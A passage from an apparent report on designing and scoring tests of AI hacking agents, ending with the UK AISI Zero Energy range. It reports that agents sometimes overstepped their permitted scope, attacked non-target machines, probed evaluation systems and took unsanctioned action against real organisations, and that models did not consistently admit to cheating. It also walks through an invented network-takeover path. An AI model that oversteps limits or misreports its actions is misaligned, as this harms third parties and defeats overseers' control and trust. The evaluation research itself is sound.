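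Security vendors run similar demonstrations. *The Agentic Attacker* (Mittelman, Soprin and colleagues, July 2026) describes six attack scenarios in a laboratory belonging to the researchers' employer, Cato Networks. The best run went from outside the network to domain administrator in 40 minutes. It started from a single prompt, but the agent also had attack tools and structured guidance, and the researchers say that improving these improved the results more than changing the model did. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain, Researchers Claim*, that run drew on lessons from the earlier scenarios. Cato has not published its prompts, so the experiment is difficult to repeat.

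The agent adapted when its first approach failed. In one run, it improvised a way to move data through a machine it already controlled. Cato's researchers wrote that such behaviour "should not be interpreted as evidence of novel attack discovery", even though the company has an interest in making the threat sound new.

### What a success supports

To complete a long planted path without a plan or step-by-step instructions, an agent must turn a general idea into commands that work on a particular machine, remember what it has gained over work that would take a human many hours, and notice when a step has failed. The failures in GOAD show that even models that know the techniques may not be able to do these things.

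Any real attack needs these abilities, whether or not the route is new. If an agent with a good scaffold fails on a planted path, that is some evidence that it could not exploit an unlisted one either. Opus 4.8 covered 54% of the techniques in GOAD without NeuroSploit and all of them with it, so anyone who saw only the first result would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with the model.

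Success is much weaker evidence that an agent can find new combinations of techniques, because an agent can succeed without that ability. For example, one agent might only be able to follow published routes, while another can also find unlisted ones. On a range with a planted path of familiar techniques, the first might succeed 80% of the time and the second 90%, to use invented figures. A success would then favour the second agent by odds of only 9 to 8. If the network had no planted path and the success rates were 5% and 40%, also invented, a success would favour the second agent by 8 to 1.

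Success also doesn't show that an agent could avoid detection. Without NeuroSploit, Opus 4.8 made four attempts at password guessing that would have locked people out of their accounts on a real network, and somebody would probably have noticed.

Real networks often contain the same textbook weaknesses as the test ranges, judging by what penetration testers and the NCSC report about certificate errors and default passwords. An attacker who wants money can choose among thousands of organisations, and doesn't need to find a new path through a well-kept network when a familiar one works elsewhere. Tests such as The Last Ones are therefore a fairly direct warning to owners of neglected networks. AISI drew the same lesson from its results and advised organisations to apply updates, control access and keep thorough logs.

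A real network may have the same kinds of weakness and still be harder to attack. Dos Santos counts 31 planted weaknesses on GOAD's five machines, about six per machine, and acknowledges that this density inflates agents' results compared with real networks. In a company with thousands of machines, a single bad certificate template may be the only way forward, and an agent has to find it among many settings it can't exploit.

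## How can a test be designed so that known techniques are not enough?

SpecterOps (2026) advertises cyber ranges for AI with "known completion paths", which make a test easy to check and score. Evaluators have to give up some of that convenience to find out whether an agent can go beyond known solutions. They can do this in several ways, each ruling out a different ordinary explanation for an agent's success.

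### Keeping the network private

The simplest precaution is to use a network that nobody has written about. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about his team's work, Ghanem (2025) explained that solutions to public hacking challenges end up online because people enjoy competing and posting write-ups. He and his colleagues list a benchmark, CTFusion, whose makers detected 71 cases of memorisation. Agents' success dropped by 29% once the makers removed these cases.

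Some researchers test agents on software flaws announced after the model's training data ends. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, review 19 papers on hacking agents and identify two problems with this approach. Details of a flaw may circulate before its official announcement, and the rule excludes older techniques that still work in many companies. They recommend changing the user names, passwords and file locations each time someone sets up the test network. They also recommend including canaries, which are distinctive strings that make it easier to detect whether a model has trained on the test material.

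A model that remembers only which techniques to try can still use that memory when the names are random. Happe and Cito couldn't rule out this kind of recall on GOAD.

The test network also has to be kept out of agents' training. A study by He and colleagues found that developers now use the same practice platforms to test agents and to train them by trial and error. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers dozens of ready-made scenarios alongside custom ones. A scenario that several laboratories can buy is probably less private than one built for a single evaluator.

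### Leaving out the planted path

Builders who plant an attack path in a test often make it easy to guess. Ghanem said that ranges made for training people tend to limit what the player can do, because each is meant to show a particular weakness. An agent can do well on such a range by working out which weakness it was built to demonstrate.

Builders can also leave out a planted attack path. They set up the network for its ordinary work, secure it as well as they can, and let the agent look for whatever they overlooked. On such a range, like AISI's Zero Energy, an agent can't succeed by guessing the builders' intentions, but it may still succeed with known techniques. The builders can leave a default password in place by accident, and a fault in the range can open a shortcut that few real companies would have. They therefore need to audit the network as a careful owner would, running mapping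 tools and fixing what they find until no complete route remains visible to the tools.

The test environment matters too. According to Ghanem, the target in most public challenges is at best a handful of small Linux systems that can all reach each other, so one scan reveals nearly everything. He wanted ranges with Windows machines, firewalls between sections of the network, monitoring, and false leads that waste the agent's time.

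Software can generate private networks with less effort by taking weaknesses from an existing collection and linking them in a new order. Ghanem objected that such networks lack a coherent story in which, for example, a document on one machine leaks information about another part of the network. A second limitation is that every weakness comes from the same collection, so an agent that has learned the collection can search for the right order without understanding anything new.

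### Writing down the anticipated paths

Before the first run, testers can write a dated list of the attack paths they expect and make no changes to it after that. Without such a list, people who have seen a successful path can easily persuade themselves that it was obvious all along, or that nobody could have foreseen it.

Mapping tools and human experts should both help find attack paths. A tool can trace chains that are too long and tedious for people to follow, while people can add routes that depend on facts the tool doesn't map. It helps if some of these experts had no part in building the network, because builders can miss places where it differs from what they intended.

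A sizeable network has too many complete routes to write out, so the list should also record single links, such as "help-desk staff can take over contractors' accounts". The evaluator can then distinguish an agent that combined listed links in an unlisted order from one that used a link nobody had considered, which is more surprising.

Each entry on the list of anticipated paths should describe a result and leave open how the agent achieves it. Happe and Cito give this advice for scoring steps, because a reference solution may name a tool that has since been replaced, and an agent that uses the replacement gets no credit. If an entry on the list named a specific tool, an ordinary step done with a different tool would look new.

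Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have failed to count, which can also estimate how many paths such a list is missing. Suppose two teams work separately. The first lists 20 paths and the second lists 15, of which 12 are also on the first list. The second team has found 60% of the first team's paths. If it has also found about 60% of all paths, the total is about 25. The two teams have listed 23 between them, so about two are missing. This assumes that the teams' oversights are unrelated. Experts with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the true number missing is probably higher.

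The NCSC reviewed Zero Energy's design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The review makes it less likely that an obvious route remained. A list of the links the reviewers considered would support more precise claims about any route an agent then found.

### Closing common routes one at a time

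Agents often favour certain weaknesses. Happe and Cito report that when Happe first tested models on a public practice machine with several weaknesses, the models always exploited the same simple ones. He and other colleagues later built a set of machines, each with one class of weakness.

Separate single-step exercises show what an agent can do with each weakness, but, as Happe and Cito say of such designs in general, they don't test whether a model can plan a whole attack. Closing routes one at a time within a single network preserves the need to plan. The evaluator runs the agent, closes the route it took, restores the network and runs the agent again. If the agent still succeeds after several closures, it doesn't depend on one technique. If it succeeds far less often after a particular repair, the evaluator learns which technique it relied on. The evaluator couldn't have learned this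 if the builders had made all the repairs together.

Since one repair can close several routes, the evaluator has to update the list of anticipated paths after every change.

### Turning off the internet

An agent with internet access can look up a write-up during a run, download a specialised tool or ask another model for help. Telling the agent not to do these things may not stop it. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

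Testing the agent offline also makes people outside the test safer. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test with open internet access in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI ran all its Zero Energy tests offline, as Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Turning off the internet stops the agent from getting help online during the test, but the model still has everything it learned in training. An offline test is also less realistic, because real attackers can look things up, so its result may understate what the same agent could do for a criminal.

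### A scripted attacker for comparison

Even with all these precautions, documented techniques might still be enough. A direct way to find out is to first run a scripted attacker, an ordinary program with no language model that uses only documented techniques.

A *playbook script* follows complete attack sequences from public write-ups. If it reaches the goal, replaying a known attack is enough to solve the test. A *search script* tries every documented technique on its list from every position it gains, in any order. If the search script reaches the goal and the playbook script doesn't, the network contains a path of documented techniques that no playbook describes.

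| Playbook script | Search script | Agent | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Replay was enough, so the success says little about novelty |
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | The agent may have found a new combination |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The agent used something missing from the script's list, or carried out a listed step better |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Nobody knows whether a path exists |

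The third row doesn't prove that the agent invented a technique. The script may lack a documented one, or it may have stopped at a small obstacle, such as an unusual file format, that a language model handles easily. Evaluators should therefore first run both scripts on an unhardened copy of the network, where they ought to succeed, because a script that fails there is too fragile to serve as a comparison.

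Existing baselines are often weaker than this. Some of the studies that Happe and Cito reviewed compared their agents with ZAP, a scanner for web applications, or with Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits. Five used PentestGPT. ZAP is a fair baseline only on tests that consist mainly of web flaws. One of its automatic modes stops after a minute by default, so an agent can beat it without doing anything remarkable.

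### Is the path unfamiliar or just long?

Hardening a system closes the short, well-known attack routes first, so the remaining routes are both longer and less familiar. If an agent succeeds less often after hardening, the cause could be the added length or the unfamiliarity.

A comparison of three versions of one network can separate them. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Version | Route that is open | Success rate |
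|---|---|---|
| A | Short and documented, 4 steps | 90% |
| B | Long and documented, 20 steps | 60% |
| C | Long and undocumented, 20 steps | 30% |

The route in version C combines documented techniques in an order that appears in no public source or list of anticipated paths. An evaluator who tested only A and C would see success fall by 60 percentage points and might blame all of it on the agent's dependence on known routes. Testing version B as well reveals that half of the fall, from A to B, comes from the route's length, and only the remaining half, from B to C, comes from its unfamiliarity.

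Length alone can easily have an effect of this size, because small risks of failure add up, as they do over the 32 steps of The Last Ones. If the agent has a 90% chance of completing each block of four steps, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of completing five blocks in a row.

The comparison only works if B and C are alike in everything except familiarity. Giving the agent written directions for the route in both versions, as Mamun and colleagues did with their expert's plan, is a better check of this than counting steps, because one step can take a minute and another a day. If the agent succeeds 75% of the time in both versions with directions, the two routes are about equally hard to carry out, and the gap without directions comes from having to find the route. If it succeeds 75% of the time in B and only 40% in C, much of the gap comes from C's route being harder to carry out.

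### How many runs are needed?

The same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so each success rate has to come from repeated runs. The usual standard has two parts. If the true rates are equal, the test should report a difference no more than 5% of the time. If they really are 60% and 30%, it should detect the difference 80% of the time. The standard formula for comparing two proportions p₁ and p₂, with average p, gives the number of runs needed for each version:

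n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 0.6 and 0.3, this is (1.96 × √0.495 + 0.84 × √0.45)² / 0.09, or about 42 runs per version.

Ten runs per version would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. In about one such experiment in eight, the agent would do at least as well on the undocumented route as on the documented one by luck. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, so telling 60% from 45% takes about 173 runs per version.

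Few published tests use nearly enough runs. Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs per model, which is also the median in the studies they reviewed. Five runs may be enough to show that an agent can do something at all, but they can't separate B from C. AISI has averaged five to ten runs per model on its suite of short exercises. In its work on token budgets, AISI acknowledged that its samples were large enough to show the effect of a bigger budget but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

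Running each of the three versions 42 times takes 126 runs. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so the whole comparison would cost about $21,000. This estimate is rough because failed runs may use more tokens than successful ones, but the total is probably much less than the salaries of the people who build such a network.

After 42 runs of each version, the evaluator knows a lot about one documented route and one undocumented route, but either may be unusual. Testing several matched pairs of routes would therefore give better evidence than running the first pair hundreds more times.

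### When every agent fails

On a range with a planted path, a failure means that the agent missed that path. Without a planted path, there may be nothing to find, so even a thousand failures in a row would not show whether the agent lacks the skill or the network is secure.

One example is the FrontierCyber test in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which uses real systems with no predefined routes. Neither of the two models compared solved a challenge at the hardest level. That result alone does not show how far the models fell short, or whether anyone could solve those challenges.

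When a model fails a test, a later model's success can show that the test was solvable. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy might have meant only that the network was secure, but they became evidence of a difference between the models once GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it. Evaluators who don't want to wait for a stronger model have a few other ways to tell why a model failed.

One way to check that a path through the network exists is to have human experts attack it from the same starting position as the agent. If they succeed, a path exists, and the time they needed is a measure of its difficulty. Ghanem said that AISI was having people solve its custom challenges for this purpose. The humans' route must then be added to the list of anticipated paths, though the agent still can't have read about it. If the experts fail too, it remains unclear whether a path exists. Happe and Cito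 point out that nobody can exactly repeat a human baseline, because another team might do better or worse.

The other main remedy is a sealed unusual path. One builder creates an unlisted combination of techniques, checks that it works, and keeps the description from everyone who runs or scores the test until they have finished. This ensures that the network has a solution and that no agent can have learned it from a public source. However, the path is again planted, so its builder may have left hints. The sealed path is also just one person's idea of an unusual route, and an agent that finds a different one may have done something more surprising. Scorers therefore have to accept any route to the goal.

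The evaluator can also do an easy check that doesn't need a hidden solution, by reopening one common route and running the agent again. If the agent still fails, something may be wrong with its tools, its connection or the network itself. If it succeeds, at least the equipment works, and the evaluator can treat the earlier failures as evidence about the hardened network or the agent's ability to attack it.

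### Token budgets

An agent can also fail because it ran out of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports tests in which researchers raised the token budget step by step. On AISI's suite of short hacking exercises, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only once they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million.

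AISI found that the number of tokens a task requires grows with the time a skilled human would need, as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The data come only from hacking and software tasks and vary a lot around this trend, but they imply that a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

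A low token cap is a particular danger in tests of novelty. An agent can follow a familiar route with few tokens, but on an unfamiliar one it has to explore, test ideas and abandon most of them. With a low cap, it will finish the familiar routes and run out of tokens partway through the others, so an agent that could find new routes will look like one that can only repeat known techniques.

In the three-version example, suppose the agent succeeds 55% of the time in version B and 5% in version C when capped at 20 million tokens, and the original 60% and 30% when capped at 100 million. The agent seems almost helpless without a documented route under the lower cap, but the results under the higher cap show that unfamiliar routes often just take it longer. If the gap kept closing at still higher caps, the main obstacle would be the amount of searching required.

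In a case from Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run used 73.1 million tokens. A token cap of 50 million, which AISI has used for its harder short exercises, would have turned at least half of those successes into failures.

Choosing a token budget is hard when performance keeps improving as the budget grows. On two of its ranges, AISI saw gains of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. Each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size takes about twice as many extra tokens as the last. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. Until more tokens stop helping, evaluators can only treat the score as a lower bound.

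Running more attempts doesn't make up for a low token limit on each one. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens cost about as much as one of 100 million, but only the long attempt lets the agent build on everything it has learned about the network. AISI suspects that extra tokens help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. Feedback on hardened networks tends to be like this, so a budget that was sufficient on an easier range may not be enough there.

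### Months of work and a short life

Building such a network takes a lot of skilled labour. Ghanem thought good ranges were scarce partly because the people able to build them were busy defending real systems. Earlier ranges were often unsuitable for language models because their builders designed them for simpler automated attackers or for human trainees.

A range can also become too easy almost immediately. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's short exercises have also become too easy. It found success rates near 100% on the longest of them, even with a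 cap of 2.5 million tokens.

A test that an agent always passes can't distinguish it from a stronger agent. It also can't support the three-version comparison, because an agent that solves A, B and C every time shows no gap between them. Builders can keep a range useful for longer by closing the routes that agents have found or by changing the starting position. AISI plans to test one starting position outside Zero Energy and one inside.

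Finally, secrecy makes results hard to check. Future models may learn the network's solution if the builders publish it, but if they keep the network secret, other researchers have to take their word that no easy route existed. Happe and Cito found the same difficulty in academic work, where researchers described the weaknesses in three of the benchmarks they had built themselves too roughly for anyone else to rebuild the benchmarks.

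A partial remedy is to publish, before the first run, a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of anticipated paths and any sealed solution. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing useful about the documents but would no longer match if someone altered them. When the builders retire the range, they can release everything, and outsiders can confirm that the list is unchanged. The retired range and its published solution can then provide the long documented route for the next comparison.

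## How can evaluators tell from the record of a run which kind of path the agent took?

Evaluators work out how an agent reached the goal mainly from the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, commands and results. A single transcript can fill dozens of pages, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, and a long attack fills many more. To classify the path, evaluators can reconstruct it from the transcript, compare it with the anticipated paths and with public write-ups, and ask independent experts to grade whatever is still in doubt.

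### Rebuilding the path

The easiest way to reconstruct the agent's path is to work backwards from the goal. The evaluator finds the command that captured the final account, identifies what it required, such as a password or a permission, and then finds the earlier command that supplied it. Repeating this leads back to the starting position, and any command outside this chain is a dead end. This might reduce a run of 900 commands to 40, which the evaluator then groups into steps. A simple rule is to start a new step whenever the agent takes control of another account, machine or setting.

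Failed attempts don't belong in the path, but they are worth keeping in a separate file. The agent may have learned something from them, and their pattern can help show whether it was searching or already knew where to go.

Evaluators also need to check the agent's claims, since the unaided models on GOAD often invented command output or mistook errors for success. In the graph database that dos Santos designed, each finding is marked as confirmed, rejected or in need of review, and the raw output behind it has a cryptographic fingerprint that would reveal any later change. Happe and Cito had professional penetration testers replay their logs. The testers could repeat an attack or try a captured password on the network itself, and the researchers checked the reported accounts and weaknesses against GOAD's configuration file. The testers also noted attacks that were "almost there", such as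 a correct request sent to the wrong server. These failures are evidence that the agent knew the technique, although they aren't part of the path.

The path is harder to follow when an agent delegates work to other agents. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (*Transect*, 2026) analysed a run in which an AI agent wrote a machine-learning paper. The agent launched sub-agents 79 times, and they produced 89% of the text. The researchers found 922 cases in which one part of the system opened a file that another had written. They point out that opening a file doesn't prove that the reader used it. To trace an attack path, an evaluator would have to find the password or fact from the file in a later command.

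### An example with eight steps

Evaluators then label each step with an ATT&CK technique. They also briefly describe the mistaken trust the step exploits, because ATT&CK's entries are so broad.

Suppose an agent starts with an ordinary employee's account and has to take over a domain controller. It succeeds by the following invented path.

| Step | What the agent takes over | Mistaken trust | On the anticipated list? |
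|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Document scanner's account | A folder open to all staff contains its password | Yes |
| 2 | File server | The scanner's account has administrative rights there | Yes |
| 3 | Technician's account | The server keeps the login ticket of a technician who used it | Yes |
| 4 | Room-booking server | The technician can edit the list of accounts that may act for other users there | No |
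| 5 | Booking service's account | The server stores the service's password | Yes |
| 6 | Certificate template | The booking service can edit a template that the owners thought was safe | No |
| 7 | Domain administrator's account | Whoever controls the template can put another person's name on a certificate | Yes |
| 8 | Domain controller | It accepts administrators' logins from any machine | Yes |

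Two of the eight steps are missing from the list, so step novelty is 2/8, or 25%. The path as a whole is still new, because no route on the list includes either of them. Without step 4, the agent could not have got past the technician's account.

Step novelty also ignores the order of the steps. Four of the seven joins between consecutive steps involve step 4 or step 6, so 57% of the joins were unlisted. If an agent chained eight listed steps in a sequence that nobody had written down, its step novelty would be zero even though the path was new.

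The percentage depends on how finely the evaluator divides the path. If steps 1 to 3 counted as one, the path would have six steps and step novelty would rise to 33%. Evaluators should therefore choose a rule for dividing paths into steps before reading any transcripts, and use it for every run.

Both unlisted steps use documented techniques. Step 4 exploits an error in resource-based delegation, and step 6 uses an abuse that Schroeder and Christensen described in 2021. The path is therefore a new combination of known techniques. If step 4 had exploited a mistaken trust that no public source describes, the agent would have used a new technique, but step novelty would still be 25%.

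### Searching for a published match

Evaluators next look for the closest public write-up. They can measure closeness by counting the steps that appear in both paths in the same order, ignoring any others in between. Suppose a blog post describes a route from a shared password through a file server to a technician's account, then through a template open to all staff to the domain controller. It contains five of the agent's eight steps (1, 2, 3, 7 and 8).

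A high overlap can mislead evaluators, because this post contains neither of the unlisted steps. Another post might cover only steps 4, 5 and 6, an overlap of three in eight, but an agent that had read it would have known the whole surprising part of the route. If a write-up contains all eight steps in order, the path is replay.

Language models can help with the comparison. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests storing solution write-ups alongside the logs. An evaluator can then ask a model to find the "critical juncture" where the agent departed from the known solution. When the run is compared with the first blog post, that point is step 4.

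The cut-off date for the search depends on the claim. To call a path new to the field, evaluators must search everything published before the run. To find out whether the model could have read about the path, they must search what was public when its training data ended, or up to the day of the run if it had internet access. They should also keep a record of their sources and search terms, so that others can judge how much weight to give a search that finds nothing.

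### Blind grading

Experts then grade the steps that have no clear match. Dubois and colleagues say raters should ideally not know what result the researcher expects.

For the same reason, the experts should get a plain description of the path without the model's name or its commentary. Someone who knows that the newest model produced a path may expect something new in it. The evaluator can mix in paths from human testers and replays of published attacks, in random order. If an expert calls a published attack new, the evaluator should trust that expert's other verdicts less.

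At least two experts should grade each path independently. Suppose they agree on 80% of the paths, and each calls three-quarters of them new combinations and the rest replay. They would agree on 62.5% by chance (0.75² + 0.25²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. With a score this low, the experts should discuss where their definitions differ before anyone relies on the grades.

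### Twelve successes by one route or by twelve

Suppose an agent succeeds in twelve runs, each on a fresh copy of the network and with no memory of the others. If it takes the same route every time, it can evidently carry out that route reliably, but the evaluators have only one path to grade. The network may offer just one practical route, or the agent may favour one it remembers from training. Removing a single permission might stop all twelve attacks.

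Twelve different routes would show that the agent doesn't depend on one method. They would also suggest that the network was less hardened than its builders believed, and the owners would have much more to repair.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to estimate the chance that the next success will use an unseen route. It is roughly the number of routes seen exactly once, divided by the number of successes. If twelve successes used twelve different routes, the estimate is 12/12, so another successful run would very probably reveal another route. If they used five routes 6, 3, 1, 1 and 1 times, the estimate is 3/12, or 25%. If they all used the same route, the estimate is zero, but the true chance could still be as high as about 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

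The agent's failed attempts can help explain why it repeats a route. If it goes almost straight to the room-booking server in every run, it may be following something it has read. If it gets there after different failed attempts each time, it more likely found the route by searching.

### Signs of discovery in behaviour

AISI highlighted the agents' behaviour on Zero Energy as well as their success. Help Net Security reports that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, built or repaired tools, and combined what they had learned from different systems. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. We would expect all four behaviours from an agent that is discovering something, but each also has a more ordinary explanation.

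An agent might write that a server probably ignores capitalization in account names. This could be a real guess, or something the agent half remembers from an article and phrases as a guess. Written reasoning may also fail to show what drove an action. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a post from July 2026, reports that models often broke the rules without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for these actions.

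A lack of stated hypotheses is weak evidence too. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed, only two of the main agent's 580 outputs received the label "Hypothesising". Each output could have only one label, so a hypothesis formed while fixing a program might not have counted.

Experiments that could prove the agent's guess wrong are better evidence, because they appear in the commands and results as well as in the agent's commentary. To test its guess about capital letters, the agent could send two requests that differ only in capitalization. The evaluator should check whether the result changed what the agent did next. But such experiments are also common in ordinary troubleshooting, and some come directly from published testing guides.

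An agent that writes its own tool may be reproducing a public one from memory, especially offline, where it can't download the original. Comparing the code with public tools can reveal this. An agent may repair a tool only because it was out of date. Trying a password from one system on another is also routine. It is more impressive if the agent works out a rule from one server's behaviour and uses it to predict how another will respond.

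None of these signs rules out that the model read about the attack in training. Developers rarely publish their training data in full, and even a search of the complete data might miss the idea if it appears in another language or in different words.

Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but less strong than they seem, because they aren't independent. Almost any capable agent that struggles with a difficult server will try several of these things. If the four signs were independent, and each were twice as likely in a discovery as in a replay, together they would favour discovery by 16 to 1. Because they overlap, the evidence is weaker than that. Behaviour can support a grade based on the anticipated list and the literature search, but it is a poor substitute for them.

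### Faults in the range

An agent can also reach the goal through a range fault, an error in the simulation. For example, Mathur reports that a setup error on Zero Energy gave the agents more internal access at the start than AISI had intended.

When a range has no planted path, every success depends on something the builders overlooked, so the evaluator can't dismiss a route just because it was unintended. The evaluator can instead ask whether the error belongs to the fictional company or to the equipment that simulates it. A real firm might have a forgotten permission on a booking server, but it would not have an account that the range's builders use to reset their virtual machines. In borderline cases, people who run real networks can say whether they would expect to find such an error.

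Dubois and colleagues recommend looking closely at successes that took suspiciously few steps, and at agents that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. If the evaluator finds a fault, the builders can fix it and run the agent again.

A path that includes a range fault may still contain a discovery. In the eight-step example, the unlisted link at step 6 could still be a real weakness even if a fault had made step 4 possible. The evaluator could test this by starting the agent from the booking server.

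### Cheating

AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that an agent takes as a shortcut to its goal. The term doesn't imply that the agent meant to deceive anyone. In the July 2026 study, agents had to find flags in simulated environments, and every model sometimes tried to cheat without any prompt to do so. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

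| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI used a language model to search the transcripts for cheating and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds, because the model may have missed some cases. The figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, those results include no successful cheating.

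At these rates, there is a 62% to 84% chance that a set of twelve runs contains at least one attempt to cheat. Rates on a large network could be quite different, but evaluators should expect some cheating in any sizeable set of runs.

Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that were not targets, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Such behaviour can look inventive. One task was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The agent wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert. The agent had built a tool and tried an unexpected route, but had found no path through the target. Agents also went beyond the permitted scope in the summer 2026 incident at AISI, which arose during 122 runs with seven models.

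Evaluators can't rely on the agent's own account of which path it took. In AISI's study, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they called their actions wrong less than half the time. Some described a forbidden action as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Evaluators therefore need to write down the scope precisely before the run.

The rebuilt path shows how much an out-of-scope action matters. If the agent needed the action to reach the goal, the run should not count as a success against the network. If the action was a dead end and gave the agent no useful information, the path is still valid, but the evaluators should report the attempt.

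### Software for reading transcripts

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it infeasible for people to check every transcript for cheating, so it built a system of AI reviewers. NIST, its parent agency, expects such tools to become more valuable as evaluators ask both whether agents solved their tasks and how.

AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes Inspect Scout, a free tool that AISI developed with the company Meridian Labs. The tool can run small programs called scanners over thousands of transcripts at once. A scanner may search for fixed words or use a language model to answer a question about the text. Existing scanners detect events such as refusals and attempts to use unavailable tools. An evaluator could write others to find the first use of each stolen password or every contact with a machine outside the permitted scope.

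Word searches can miss a lot. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using terms such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but models also refused in other words. A search for the names of attack techniques would probably have the same problem, since an agent can use a technique without naming it.

Transect, which builds on Inspect Scout, produces a timeline of a run that shows what the agent was doing at each point, when it launched sub-agents, and when the scaffold condensed its memory. Each label links to the relevant part of the transcript so a reviewer can check it. Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a research task, and its labels would need new definitions for hacking. By default, Transect selects the earliest successful attempt if there is one, so comparing successes with failures requires changing that setting.

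### How reliable are models as graders?

Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label every output five times. All five labels matched for 474 of the 580 outputs, or 81.7%. This shows the grader was fairly consistent, but a model can make the same mistake five times. Checking whether the labels are correct requires comparing them with labels from human experts.

Dubois and colleagues list several known weaknesses of model graders. They can overlook things in the middle of long transcripts and report content that isn't there. Some prefer longer answers, or answers from themselves and similar models. Occasionally a grader starts doing the task instead of assessing it. Splitting transcripts into shorter parts helps, as does making the grader cite the relevant lines and explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. A grader from a different developer may also be less likely to favour the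 agent.

Another problem is that when unlisted steps are rare, most of a grader's flags can be wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 steps are unlisted, and that a grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 18 unlisted steps and 49 others, so only 27% of its flags will be right. Human experts will still have only 67 flagged steps to check instead of 1,000. They should also check a random sample of the unflagged steps, because the grader will have missed two unlisted ones.

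## What did the Zero Energy test find?

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, in every run they completed. AISI concluded that the models had found "attack paths that we did not intentionally place". The result is probably the best evidence from any cyber range that agents can get through a hardened network without a planted route. The novelty of their routes is harder to judge because the range contained an error and lacked several protections.

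### The network and the task

Zero Energy is one of a series of harder ranges that AISI built after Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from SpecterOps, the company that maintains BloodHound. Mathur confuses the two ranges in describing Zero Energy as a simulation of a "weakly defended company network". AISI used almost the same words for The Last Ones, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

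Help Net Security lists some of the range's protections. Single sign-on lets employees use one login for many applications, so they have fewer passwords to lose. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, so powerful accounts no longer leave login tickets on ordinary machines. This counters the identity snowball attacks that Dunagan and colleagues studied. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, which makes it much harder to pass on somebody else's login. Endpoint protection, software that watches each machine for malicious programs, makes well-known attack tools risky to use.

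Each agent started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many attack tools. The agent could connect to the network but had no username or password for the company's domains. Many tests give the agent an ordinary employee's account, which can read much of the directory. On Zero Energy, the agents did not have this information until they obtained an account themselves.

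The agents' goal was the NT hash of the built-in Administrator account in the research domain. An NT hash is a 128-bit number that Windows computes from a password. Some Windows services accept proof that a user has the hash instead of requiring the password, so a stolen hash can be as useful as a stolen password. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, an agent had to supply the correct hash to succeed, and AISI gave it the objective without any hints. The unaided models on GOAD sometimes claimed successes they had not achieved. Such false claims could not have inflated the score here, because a made-up hash would have only a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of being correct. AISI separately monitored the agents to keep them within the limits of the test.

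### Had anyone looked for a route?

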